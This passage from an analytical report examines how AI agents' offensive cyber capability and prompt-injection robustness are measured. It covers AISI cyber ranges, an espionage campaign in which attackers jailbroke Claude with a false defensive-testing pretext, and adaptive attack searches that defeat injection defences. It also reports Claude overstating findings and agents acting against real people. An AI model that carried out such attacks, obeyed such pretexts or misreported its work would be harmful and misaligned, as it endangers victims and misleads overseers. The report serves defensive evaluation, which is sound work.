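AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports the first complete solution of the range The Last Ones. Mythos Preview, to which Anthropic restricted access, finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published a month later, reports that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of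 10 attempts and solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts per checkpoint, chance could explain some of the improvement on The Last Ones.

In both months the agent started with access to the network, so the threat model assumes a user who already has access or has help from someone who does. Gaining access may be hard for a novice. The ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. An agent that set off an alert on the third step could still finish all 32, whereas a company with staff monitoring its network might have stopped the attack there. AISI therefore limits its conclusion to small, weakly defended and vulnerable systems, and says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended ones.

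In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a harder range, a hardened company network in which the agent had to gain control of the research systems. The table combines AISI's account with details from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

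| Condition | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Route to the goal | A planted chain of vulnerabilities | No planted route |
| Starting point | Inside the network | A machine with network access but no login credentials; a configuration error exposed more internal systems than AISI intended |
| Automated defences | None | Endpoint protection and signed or encrypted internal traffic, among others; some Windows protections were off |
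| People responding to alerts | None | None |
| Model safeguards | AISI's two posts don't mention them | Disabled |
| Budget or cost | Up to 100 million tokens per attempt | Median of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra |
| Completed attacks | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10, then 6 of 10 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 uninterrupted runs; GPT-5.6 Sol: none |

The researchers kept the internet off throughout. This was a sensible precaution, since AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) recounts that agents in an earlier evaluation had acted against real people.

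Nobody laid out a path for the models to find in the new range, which answers one objection to the old one, but it still has no security team, and that is a serious gap. AISI nevertheless called the results "a floor, not a ceiling" (quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). This is reasonable as an estimate of the models' ability, because a better harness, a bigger budget or a human guide might all have helped. However, the configuration error is a reason to think the results may overstate that ability. The models were also tested on an unwatched network, so the results don't set a minimum for what an attacker would achieve against a watched one.

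Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre made a similar distinction. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports him saying that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Help Net Security reports that he also thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. The two statements are consistent if many companies lack a capable security team.

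AISI didn't measure uplift, which is how much the models would help a human attacker, so it can't be calculated even from 12 completed attacks out of 12. A novice would owe nearly all of that success to the models, while an expert who could have broken in anyway would mostly save time.

### Compliance and the capability to cause harm

An agent with safeguards may refuse to break into a network even if it is able to. AgentHarm, a benchmark that Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues published in 2024, measured how often agents complied with malicious requests. Its 110 basic tasks cover categories such as fraud, harassment and cybercrime, and most need several tool calls. The researchers scored whether the agent refused and, if it didn't, how much of the task it completed. Leading models of the time often complied without any jailbreak. Simple jailbreak templates made them comply more, and the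 jailbroken agents could still carry out tasks with several steps.

AgentHarm uses simulated tools, which make the test safe to run and easy to repeat but remove most of the obstacles a criminal would face. A simulated mail tool has no spam filter, and no accountant questions a new bank account on an invoice. A high score shows that an agent will carry out harmful requests and can make the right tool calls in a sensible order, but not that a fraud would succeed against a real victim.

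More recent figures show compliance and capability moving in opposite directions. On OpenAI's own set of hacking jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. By that measure Astra is much the safer model. On Zero Energy, with safeguards disabled, Astra finished every uninterrupted run and Sol never finished. For a single attempt,

P( harm ) = P( agent complies ) × P( attack succeeds | agent complies )

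If every request that wasn't refused counts as compliance, this gives 0.41 × 0 = 0 for Sol and 0.085 × 1 = 0.085 for Astra. These aren't estimates of real risk, because the two factors come from different tests. A real attack would also take hours, during which the model could refuse or the developer could close the account, though a determined user could keep rephrasing the request. But they show how a new model can refuse more often than the old one and still be more useful to an attacker.

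### The GTG-1002 campaign

Observed misuse shows what attackers do when safeguards are on and targets are real. The best-known case is described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). The company detected suspicious activity in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002.

The law firm Paul, Weiss summarises the main claims in *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It got around Claude's safeguards by falsely telling the model that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Claude then carried out 80% to 90% of the operation independently. Anthropic reported that the attackers succeeded in a small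 number of cases, and that Claude sometimes overstated its findings or claimed to have credentials that didn't work.

The 80% to 90% figure is the share of the work that Claude did, not a success rate or a measure of uplift. A state-sponsored group can presumably break into companies without Claude, so the uplift on any one target might be small. The gain would come from needing fewer people for each operation. If the figure reflects hours of labour, and labour was the group's only constraint, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations, since 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 and 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. Any time staff spent checking Claude's false claims would reduce this gain.

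Security researchers criticised the report for leaving out indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses and file fingerprints that other organisations could look for in their own systems. Without these indicators, defenders couldn't check whether the same group had attacked them, and outsiders had little evidence beyond Anthropic's own account of how much of the work Claude had done.

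## Which defences are tested, and what the attacker knows about them

A stranger who emails the mail assistant may have to get past a model trained to ignore instructions in email, a filter that screens incoming text, and a rule that the user approves every outgoing message. Two studies that assume the same stranger can report very different success rates because they tested different systems or because only one let the stranger study the defences first.

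### Describing the tested system

To identify an agent, a study should report more than the model's name. The table lists the other details, using the mail assistant's base case as the example.

| Detail | Mail assistant, base case | What can go wrong if a study leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | One dated version | The vendor updates the model under the same name, and nobody can repeat the result |
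| Harness | How it presents tool results, and its limits on steps and cost | An agent that runs out of budget before it reaches the payload looks secure |
| Permissions | Read, search, and send to any address | If the assistant can't email outsiders, no theft by email can succeed, however weak the model |
| Filters | None | Readers credit the model with the filter's work |
| Approval prompts | None | A draft that no user would have approved counts as a theft |
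| Monitoring | None | Readers can't tell whether the vendor would have closed the attacker's account after a few failures |
| Safeguards switched off | None | Readers take a result without safeguards for a result about the product on sale |

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, measured how much an attack's success depends on the harness. They tested 19 models in Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple harness in which the model issues one shell command per turn. They then replayed some of the successful attacks in the commercial harnesses Claude Code and Codex CLI, keeping the model and task the same. Only 102 of 456 (22.4%) succeeded again.

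The replay doesn't show that the commercial harnesses stop 78% of attacks. The researchers chose attacks that had already worked once, and because agents vary from run to run, some would probably have failed on a second try in the original harness too. The replay also couldn't find attacks that fail in Mini-SWE-Agent but work in Claude Code. More than half of the replays used GPT-4o-mini, which finished the user's task in only 20.5% of its runs in Claude Code and 13.6% in Codex CLI. A model that can't do the user's task in an unfamiliar harness probably can't do the attacker's either. Gemini 3 Flash Preview finished 62.2% of user tasks, and 35.7% of the attacks on it succeeded again.

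A cost cap can also make a model look more robust than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest ASR of the 19 models, at 3.2%, but a cost cap had cut its runs short. Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating the figure as a sign of robustness.

A result against a bare model may overstate the danger of a product that adds filters and approval prompts, or understate the danger of one that gives the model more tools and more untrusted text to read. Results from products are just as hard to apply to bare models, because when a product resists an attack, the result doesn't show which part stopped it. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, found that a standard attack from the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded only 0.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence installed, so any filter placed in front of that model would have looked highly effective against the attack.

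A model can appear secure because it makes mistakes when calling tools. In tests by He and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B often made small syntax errors in its tool calls, such as a missing brace, so the harness couldn't run them. A version of the model with extra training against injection made fewer of these errors and completed 78.3% of user tasks, compared with 59.8% for the original. A more forgiving harness would presumably have helped the original model complete more of both the user's and the attacker's tasks.

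### Static and adaptive tests

In a static test, researchers install a defence, run the agent on a benchmark with a fixed set of payloads, and count how often the attacker's action takes place. The payloads are often older than the defence, and its developers may have trained it on similar ones. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of the 37 attack papers in their *Landscape* survey used automated optimisation, while most defence evaluations still used hand-written templates.

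An adaptive test puts the defence inside the attacker's loop. The attacker tries a payload on the defended agent, scores the result, keeps the most promising attempts and uses them to write the next ones. The loop ends when an attack succeeds or the budget runs out. Let s(a, t, D) be 1 if payload a achieves the attacker's goal on task t against defence D, and 0 otherwise. Over n tasks,

static ASR = (1/n) Σₜ s(a₀, t, D)

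adaptive ASR = (1/n) Σₜ maxₐ s(a, t, D)

where a₀ is a payload chosen without regard to D, and the maximum covers every payload the attacker tries. A longer search can only raise the adaptive figure, so it is a minimum for what a better attacker could achieve. In practice, studies often count only the new payloads, which is why an adaptive figure sometimes comes out below the static one.

Adaptive attackers don't have to know what the defence is. Some see only whether each attempt worked, while others know the defence's design and can watch its decisions.

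### Nasr and colleagues' twelve defences

In the best-known adaptive evaluation, *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences. Most of these had shown attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The researchers used four families of attack. The first follows the model's gradients, the second trains a language model by reinforcement learning to write payloads, and the third has a language model repeatedly rewrite the best payloads so far. The fourth relied on human attackers, more than 500 of whom took part in an online competition. The researchers defined three levels of access: white-box, black-box with the model's output probabilities, and black-box with text only. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to beat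 it. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

Two of the defences modify the prompt. Spotlighting adds markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. On AgentDojo, static attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model to ignore injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2% with static attacks to 96% with the adaptive search. The search evaded three of the four filters more than 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time, helped by access to each filter's verdict and confidence score.

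The MELON defence runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and attributes any tool call that appears in both runs to an injection. The search attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of it.

Human participants were the strongest attackers. In a selected subset of scenarios, they succeeded in every one, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. However, a scenario counted as a human success if any one of hundreds of participants succeeded.

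The researchers warn against using their figures to rank the defences, since they tested each one on the benchmarks from its original paper. Some of the 12 defences mainly target jailbreaks. The researchers think filters may still be worth having because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

These results are a reason to be wary of newer figures from tests that use only fixed attacks. Nguyen and colleagues found that adding explicit warnings about injection to the prompt cut the mean attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3% on a set of tasks where agents were especially vulnerable. That was the largest reduction among the five defences they compared, but the attacks were not adapted to the defences. Spotlighting had looked even better in fixed-attack tests, then did worse against an adaptive attack.

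### Does it matter what the attack costs?

Nasr and colleagues assume the attacker has a lot of computing power. A critic could object that nearly any defence breaks under those conditions, so a 95% success rate is little help in estimating what the attack costs or whether a criminal would bother.

They say they test whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. Security researchers usually assume a powerful attacker so that the result reflects the strength of the defence instead of the attacker's limitations. Ciphers also depend on limits to computing power, but breaking a good one would take more than anyone has. A defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day does not offer comparable protection.

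This is a good answer to a developer who claims that a defence stops prompt injection. It is less helpful to a company deciding whether to give its staff a mail assistant, because the company needs to know whether an attack costs ten dollars or a hundred thousand. Two later studies limited the attacker's budget, and both tested PIGuard on AgentDojo.

| Study | Model | What the attacker knows | Search budget | Static ASR | Adaptive ASR |
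|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | The defence, the user's task and the agent's responses | 200 attempts per case | 4.9% | 52.5% |
| He and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Same | Same | 0.0% | 55.7% |
| Ma and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | How often each payload succeeded | Six rounds of rewriting | 0.0% | 4.6% |
| Ma and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Same | Same | 0.0% | 28.0% |
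| Ma and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Same | Same | 0.0% | 8.2% |

Getting past PIGuard doesn't take a computing cluster, so the objection that such attacks need too much compute is now much weaker, at least for this filter. Where He and colleagues succeeded on Gemini, the median number of attempts was 4.5, excluding the cases where they never succeeded.

On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same filter let through 52.5% of attacks in one study and 4.6% in another. The first study's attacker could tailor a payload to each user request, while the second's had to write one payload for many requests it couldn't see. The studies also used different samples of AgentDojo cases, so the attacker's knowledge may not explain the whole gap.

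Knowing more about the defence can even make an attacker less successful. When Ma and colleagues gave their attacker model the reasons each payload had failed and the scores PIGuard had given it, the attack success rate (ASR) on GPT-4o-mini fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The model focused on getting past the filter, and the payloads that got through were worse at steering the agent.

### Policies enforced outside the model

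All 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked depend on a language model or a classifier to resist or recognise the attack. Narisetty and colleagues read OpenAI's remark that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved" as a concession about defences of this kind. They also cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, against which attackers succeeded far more often when they could keep trying. Such vendor statements are useful warnings, but a customer can't learn from them how often attacks succeed against a product with all its safeguards on.

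*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) distinguishes system-level defences from those that retrain the model or change the text it reads. System-level defences sit outside the model and restrict what the agent can do, without having to recognise an injection. Narisetty and colleagues compare them to the reference monitor, an idea from 1972. A reference monitor checks every action against a policy, resists tampering, and is small enough for people to verify.

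CaMeL divides the work between two models. If the user asks the mail assistant to summarise unread messages, the first model sees only that request and writes a short program that fetches the messages, has them summarised and shows the result. The second model reads the messages but can't call tools. The harness runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks every tool call against a policy. Even if the attacker's email completely fools the second model, the program has no step that sends mail, so the contract stays in the mailbox. The user may still get a misleading summary, which CaMeL's developers explicitly don't try to prevent. They also demonstrated two side channels, or indirect ways for information to leak.

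Progent uses an ordinary agent and checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a list of rules. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and can revise them as the agent reads more, while ordinary code enforces them. Prompt injection doesn't work on the code, but an attacker may be able to influence the revisions.

Both defences can make agents less useful. Narisetty and colleagues report that with OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and no attack, He and colleagues measured 38.0% versus 57.6%. Under attack, CaMeL took 165 seconds per task, compared with 11 for the undefended agent. On AgentDyn, which has more open-ended tasks, an evaluation cited by Ma and colleagues found that CaMeL let no attacks through but completed none of the users' tasks, whichever model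 it used. An agent can stop every attack by doing nothing, so an ASR means little without the share of user tasks completed.

### The Progent tests

Progent's developers reported that it cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. They also attacked the model that revises Progent's rules, while a simulated user approved every change, and reported success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2%.

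In 2026, Narisetty and colleagues reproduced and extended this work with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites and ran everything three times. Their adaptive attack was a single hand-made template that presented the attacker's action as routine, in the hope that the rule-writing model would permit it.

| Suite | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
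|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The drop from 25.8% to 4.2% is good evidence that Progent stops standard attacks on this model. The adaptive attack's 2.6% is much weaker evidence, because on average that attack did worse than the standard one. The researchers think the polite framing meant for the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey. A sensible attacker would have used the standard template on Slack and the adaptive one on banking, which would bring the mean to about 4.8%. The workspace suite lowers every mean without testing Progent, because the model ignored injections there even with no defence.

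The researchers acknowledge other limits. They used the same small model to write Progent's rules, whereas its developers had used GPT-4o, and they didn't try a gradient-based attack or one that used only tools the rules already allowed. The work hasn't been peer reviewed, and their company builds security tools on the same principle. Progent also cut the share of user tasks completed under the standard attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, so some of the security may come from the agent doing less.

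Ma and colleagues ran a stronger test, first published in June 2026. They tried ten defences on 389 AgentDojo cases, using Gemini 3.1 Pro to write and revise the payloads. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, their attack had a 7.7% success rate against Progent, no better than the static attack. Against DRIFT, which also restricts the agent's actions but has a language model judge some of them, the success rate rose from 2.6% with the static attack to 6.4% with theirs. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced the number of completed tasks the most on four of the five models.

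This supports the idea that a rule in code is harder to attack than a model's judgement. But the attacker didn't know which defence it faced and had only six rounds. To save money, the researchers also ran the search against a version of Progent that used a different rule-writing model from the one in the final test, so they describe the result as a lower bound. Neither team tested Progent with the methods that broke the 12 earlier defences, which used full knowledge of the design, a large budget and hundreds of people. Progent's usefulness also varied a lot, as agents using it lost at most 7 percentage points on AgentDojo but completed fewer than 7% of tasks on AgentDyn.

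### What a security claim leaves out

Every defence has attacks it isn't meant to stop. AttriGuard, from He and colleagues, reruns each step of the agent's work with the commands in outside text toned down. If the agent no longer makes the same tool call, AttriGuard treats the call as caused by the outside text and blocks it. This check can't help in the two cases the researchers exclude from their threat model. If an attack only changes what the agent writes, there is no tool call to check. If the user has told the agent to do whatever a file says, the outside text is supposed to cause the call.

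These exclusions removed 4 of AgentDojo's 96 user tasks and 62 of its 944 attack cases. AttriGuard then stopped every static attack in the remaining 882. Even if all 62 excluded attacks had succeeded, ASR would have been 6.6% (62 / 944), so the exclusions can't have changed the benchmark result much. They may matter more in real use, since nobody knows how often people tell an agent to work through a to-do list or deal with their inbox. Ma and colleagues found that such requests are riskier. Their attack got past PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini in 54.2% of cases when the user left the choice of action to outside content, compared with 17.3% when the user specified everything. The 54.2% figure comes from only 24 cases, based on four user tasks.

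It can be hard to decide whether an attack falls under an exclusion. In the adaptive tests, 4 of 61 attacks got past AttriGuard on Gemini and 6 of 61 on Llama. All of them tried to get the agent to visit a certain website, which the agent could mistake for a reasonable way to help the user. He and colleagues counted these as failures of the defence, but a less scrupulous team might have classed them as delegation and reported no successful attacks.

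Wang and colleagues criticise benchmarks for leaving out most tasks in which an agent has to act on what it reads. These omissions make defences that keep outside text away from decisions look better, because few of the remaining tasks need that text to influence a decision. For example, a user might tell a mail assistant to read a stranger's email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to the calendar. The email then has to influence the assistant's action. Narisetty and colleagues note that current systems handle this by asking the user to approve the action, which tires the user and gives the attacker a person to trick.

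Some papers exclude certain attack methods from their tests. In *AgentVisor*, Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026) report an attack success rate of 0.65%, but they test only hand-written attacks, so the figure applies to attackers who reuse known templates. They argue that optimised attacks are resource-intensive, often fail to transfer, and are less common in practice. This reasoning is fair for the gibberish that gradient-based searches produce, but less so for plain-language payloads that a model can improve in six rounds.

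Threat models most often exclude attacks by the user. Wang and colleagues observe that researchers generally treat the user's prompt as trusted, and Ma and colleagues state that assumption explicitly. If a fraudster asked an agent to send fake invoices, CaMeL would write a program to send them, and Progent would write rules that allow it. Neither system is meant to police its own user, so this isn't a defect, but a vendor that sells one of them as making agents "secure" should mention it.

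CaMeL assumes that the user's request can be trusted, but this assumption can fail even when the user is honest. A stranger might email the user instructions for the assistant to steal from them. If the user copies that email into the chat and asks the assistant to deal with it, CaMeL's planning model treats the stranger's instructions as part of the request and may write the theft into its program. A test that left the same email in the inbox would miss this failure.

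## Attempts, success rates and what they measure

Studies calculate attack success rate (ASR) using different denominators. In March 2026, the security company Gray Swan published results from a public competition that counted attempts, submissions and successes separately, so the same attacks give several success rates. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition, in which 464 people spent three weeks attacking agents built on 13 models for a share of $40,000 in prizes. The models were given random names so that participants didn't know whose model they were attacking.

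### Attempts, submissions and scenarios

Each scenario started partway through a conversation between a user and an agent. In each attempt, the participant wrote text to fill a slot in one email, file, web page or tool result, the agent took its next turn, and the participant read the response. Participants could keep trying and submit an attack for judging when they thought it had worked.

| Divide by | Calculation | ASR |
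|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 8,648 successes / 271,588 attempts | 3.2% |
| Submissions | 8,648 successes / 67,634 submissions | 12.8% |
| Scenarios, Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 scenarios with at least one success / 37 | 35.1% |
| Scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37 scenarios with at least one success / 37 | 100% |

The competition had 41 scenarios, but the model results leave out four from a pilot round.

The submission figure depends partly on the participants' judgement. If they had submitted only the attacks they felt sure about, the figure would have been higher with the same models. In the attempt figure, a working attack that nobody submitted counts as a failure. Dziemian and colleagues use the attempt figure, which ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

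Attackers failed in 99.5% of their attempts on Opus 4.5 but still broke more than a third of its scenarios. A vendor could truthfully cite the failure rate, and a critic the share of scenarios broken. The failure rate describes a typical attempt, including the clumsy ones. The share of scenarios broken measures what a crowd can find with about 12,000 attempts at one model, and it can only rise with more attempts.

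### What counted as a success

In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. In one example, the user asks which emails are urgent, and the attacker wants the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the agent does this but mentions a strange instruction in one of the emails, the attack fails.

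A program checked the agent's actions against the target action. A language model then scored the final response from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment, with a pass mark of 7. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both judges, 7 used only the program and 2 used only the language model.

The concealment rule makes these rates lower than they would be on a benchmark such as AgentDojo, which checks only whether the action took place. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action about 16% of the time and met the remaining criteria in about 53% of those cases, which gives its 8.5% rate. Opus 4.5 met the remaining criteria in 23.7% of such cases, so without the rule its rate would have been roughly 2% instead of 0.5%. The rule makes sense for an attacker who needs to go unnoticed, but less so for the theft of the mail assistant's contract, because the attacker has the contract even if the assistant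 tells the user afterwards.

### Whether the rates are an upper bound

Participants saw the whole conversation up to the agent's turn and knew exactly which action they had to get the agent to take. A stranger emailing the mail assistant would know much less. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that this is more permissive than real conditions. They conclude that their rates are an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, not an estimate of how often real attacks occur. They also asked vendors to switch off any filters they normally run in front of their models, which should have raised the rates further.

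The rates are not real-world frequencies, but the claim that they are an "upper bound" is harder to defend. The same participants would probably have done no better with less information, but they tried a finite number of attacks, and other attackers with more time might do better. As in any adaptive test, the best attack the participants found sets only a minimum for what attackers can achieve. The attack success rate (ASR) is lower still because it averages the best attacks with all the failed attempts.

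When the researchers repeated successful attacks on the models those attacks had come from, the ones on Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. Someone who has found an attack that breaks Opus 4.5 in one scenario can therefore expect it to work there about 50% of the time, which is 100 times the supposed upper bound. The mail assistant's attacker can look for such an attack by rehearsing on their own account, then send only their best email.

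Participants were still finding successful attacks when the competition ended, at about the same rate per attempt as before. One participant wrote all 63 nearly identical versions of an attack that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. If that person had not taken part, the measured success rates would probably have been lower, but the models would have been just as vulnerable.

A more extreme case involves Claude Code's Auto Mode, a setting that replaces approval prompts with an automatic safety check. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of Auto Mode that Anthropic commissioned. An outside firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then reported success rates of roughly 60% to 80% on a small sample. His attack arranged the agent's surroundings so that its own reasonable steps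 ran his code, without any malicious instruction. Willison agreed with a reader that this isn't classic prompt injection and called it a "confused environment attack". Rehberger's result therefore doesn't contradict the firm's, but a customer who took the firm's result to mean that Auto Mode was safe around hostile websites would have been wrong.

If none of n independent attack attempts succeeds, the true success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 720 runs, that upper bound is 0.4%. However, ten runs of the same scenario are far from independent, and counting only the 72 scenarios as trials raises the bound to 4.2%. Both bounds apply only to attacks like the ones tested.

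### Success within k attempts

An attacker with several tries needs only one of them to work. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and

P( at least one success in k attempts ) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures that can be used to check this formula. In an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, strong attacks succeeded at least once 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. The table compares these figures with the formula and with an invented case in which some scenarios are easier to break than others.

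| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured, Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% |
| Formula, with p = 4.7% everywhere | 4.7% | 38.2% | 99.2% |
| Invented case: p = 7.5% in 63% of scenarios, zero in the rest | 4.7% | 34.1% | 63.0% |

The formula's estimate is a little too high at ten attempts and far too high at a hundred. In the invented case, the attacker soon breaks nearly all the vulnerable scenarios, and further attempts on the others never succeed. Whenever p varies between scenarios, even by less than in this case, the average success rate over several attempts is lower than the formula gives for the average p.

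The close match doesn't show that 37% of the scenarios were safe, because a hypothetical case with two adjustable numbers can easily fit three data points. The hard scenarios might instead break once in several thousand attempts, and then the success rate would climb well past 63% with more attempts. The data stop at a hundred attempts, so they can't distinguish these possibilities.

Results from the 2026 competition also suggest large differences between scenarios. The roughly 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 averaged about 324 for each of the 37 scenarios. If the success rate were 0.5% in every scenario, the formula would predict at least one success in 80% of them, or about 30, but participants broke only 13. Participants could choose where to spend their time, so some of the gap may be due to their concentrating on certain scenarios.

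Dependence between attempts can also lower the measured figure. If the second attempt is a light rewording of the first, a model that resisted the first will probably resist the second. In the competition, the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so a lot of the attempts must have shared the same ideas. But dependence can also help an attacker, who may learn from each failure and do better on the tenth attempt than on the first, as when Chen and colleagues' attacker rewrote its payloads using feedback. The formula can underestimate the success rate of such an attacker.

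### Figures for newer models

The Opus 4.5 figures date from 2025 and no longer describe the strongest models. VentureBeat reports results from the system card (the developer's published report on a model's tests) for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Schneier (2026) quotes results for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

| Model and test | 1 attempt | More attempts, measured | More attempts, by the formula |
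|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, using a graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% by the 200th | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| Opus 5, same benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |

The formula again gives figures that are too high. The gap for Opus 5 looks small, but rounding alone can't explain it, since even a one-attempt rate of 0.15% would give 2.2% within 15 attempts.

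A single attack success rate for Opus 4.6 would not show how much the results varied with the setting and the use of safeguards. In one setting, safeguards reduced the rate from 78.6% to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, even without safeguards.

The rates of 4.7% for Opus 4.5 and 0.2% for Opus 5 come from different benchmarks, so the drop should not be read as a twentyfold improvement. TechFeed explains that the newer benchmark replaced the older Agent Red Teaming, on which Claude models had almost no room left to improve. The new one uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Comparing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 is sounder because both took the same test. Other developers' models did much worse on it, with attack success rates within 15 attempts of 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Anthropic helped develop the benchmark, and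 Gray Swan shares competition attacks with the developers whose models they broke, so newer models may have been trained on similar attacks.

Results for browser agents appear to have improved even more. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of zero across 129 test scenarios. For Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports a rate of 31.5% per attempt across 129 browser environments, with an adaptive attacker and before safeguards were applied. The Decoder says the Opus 5 result applies to Anthropic's own software, where safeguards may have been on, so the test conditions may have differed.

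OpenAI reports robustness instead, where a higher score is better. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives GPT-6 Sol's scores as 99.99% for direct injection and 97.13% for indirect. The second score implies that 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 2.0% for Opus 5, which covers 15 attempts and came from different attacks. If 2.87% is the rate for one attempt, the formula gives 35% for 15. VentureBeat makes a similar objection to comparing GPT-5.5's robustness score of 0.963, which came from known attacks, with the 31.5% for Opus 4.8.

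The newest figures come from Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, which launched in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, with Anthropic's models close behind. The worst result was 94.3%, for Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* repeats both numbers as attack success rates without mentioning the 15 attacks. Solving the formula for a single attack shows that Gemini's rate could be as low as 0.16%, but a reader of the Fakti.bg article would probably take 2.3% as the risk from one malicious web page.

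### How the 2025 competition reached 100%

Gray Swan ran a larger competition in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios. Just over 62,000 of those attempts (3.4%) succeeded. The paper nevertheless reports a 100% policy violation rate, because participants broke every model in every scenario at least once.

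These figures are compatible because participants made so many attempts. Spread evenly, 1.8 million attempts come to about 1,860 for each combination of model and scenario. Even if only one attempt in 500 worked, the chance of at least one success in 1,860 would be 98%. The 100% figure means that no model was immune in any scenario, but it is almost no guide to how hard each one was to break.

The paper also gives an overall ASR of 12.7%, with 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones. Zou and colleagues define their ASR as a share of user sessions, so these figures can't be shares of the 1.8 million attempts. A session presumably often contained several attempts.

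The researchers then built a benchmark from 4,700 attacks that had worked in the competition, taking up to five for each combination of model and scenario, and ran them on 19 models. A single attack broke 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks, the share was close to 100% for most models, and with a hundred, nearly every model failed in nearly every scenario.

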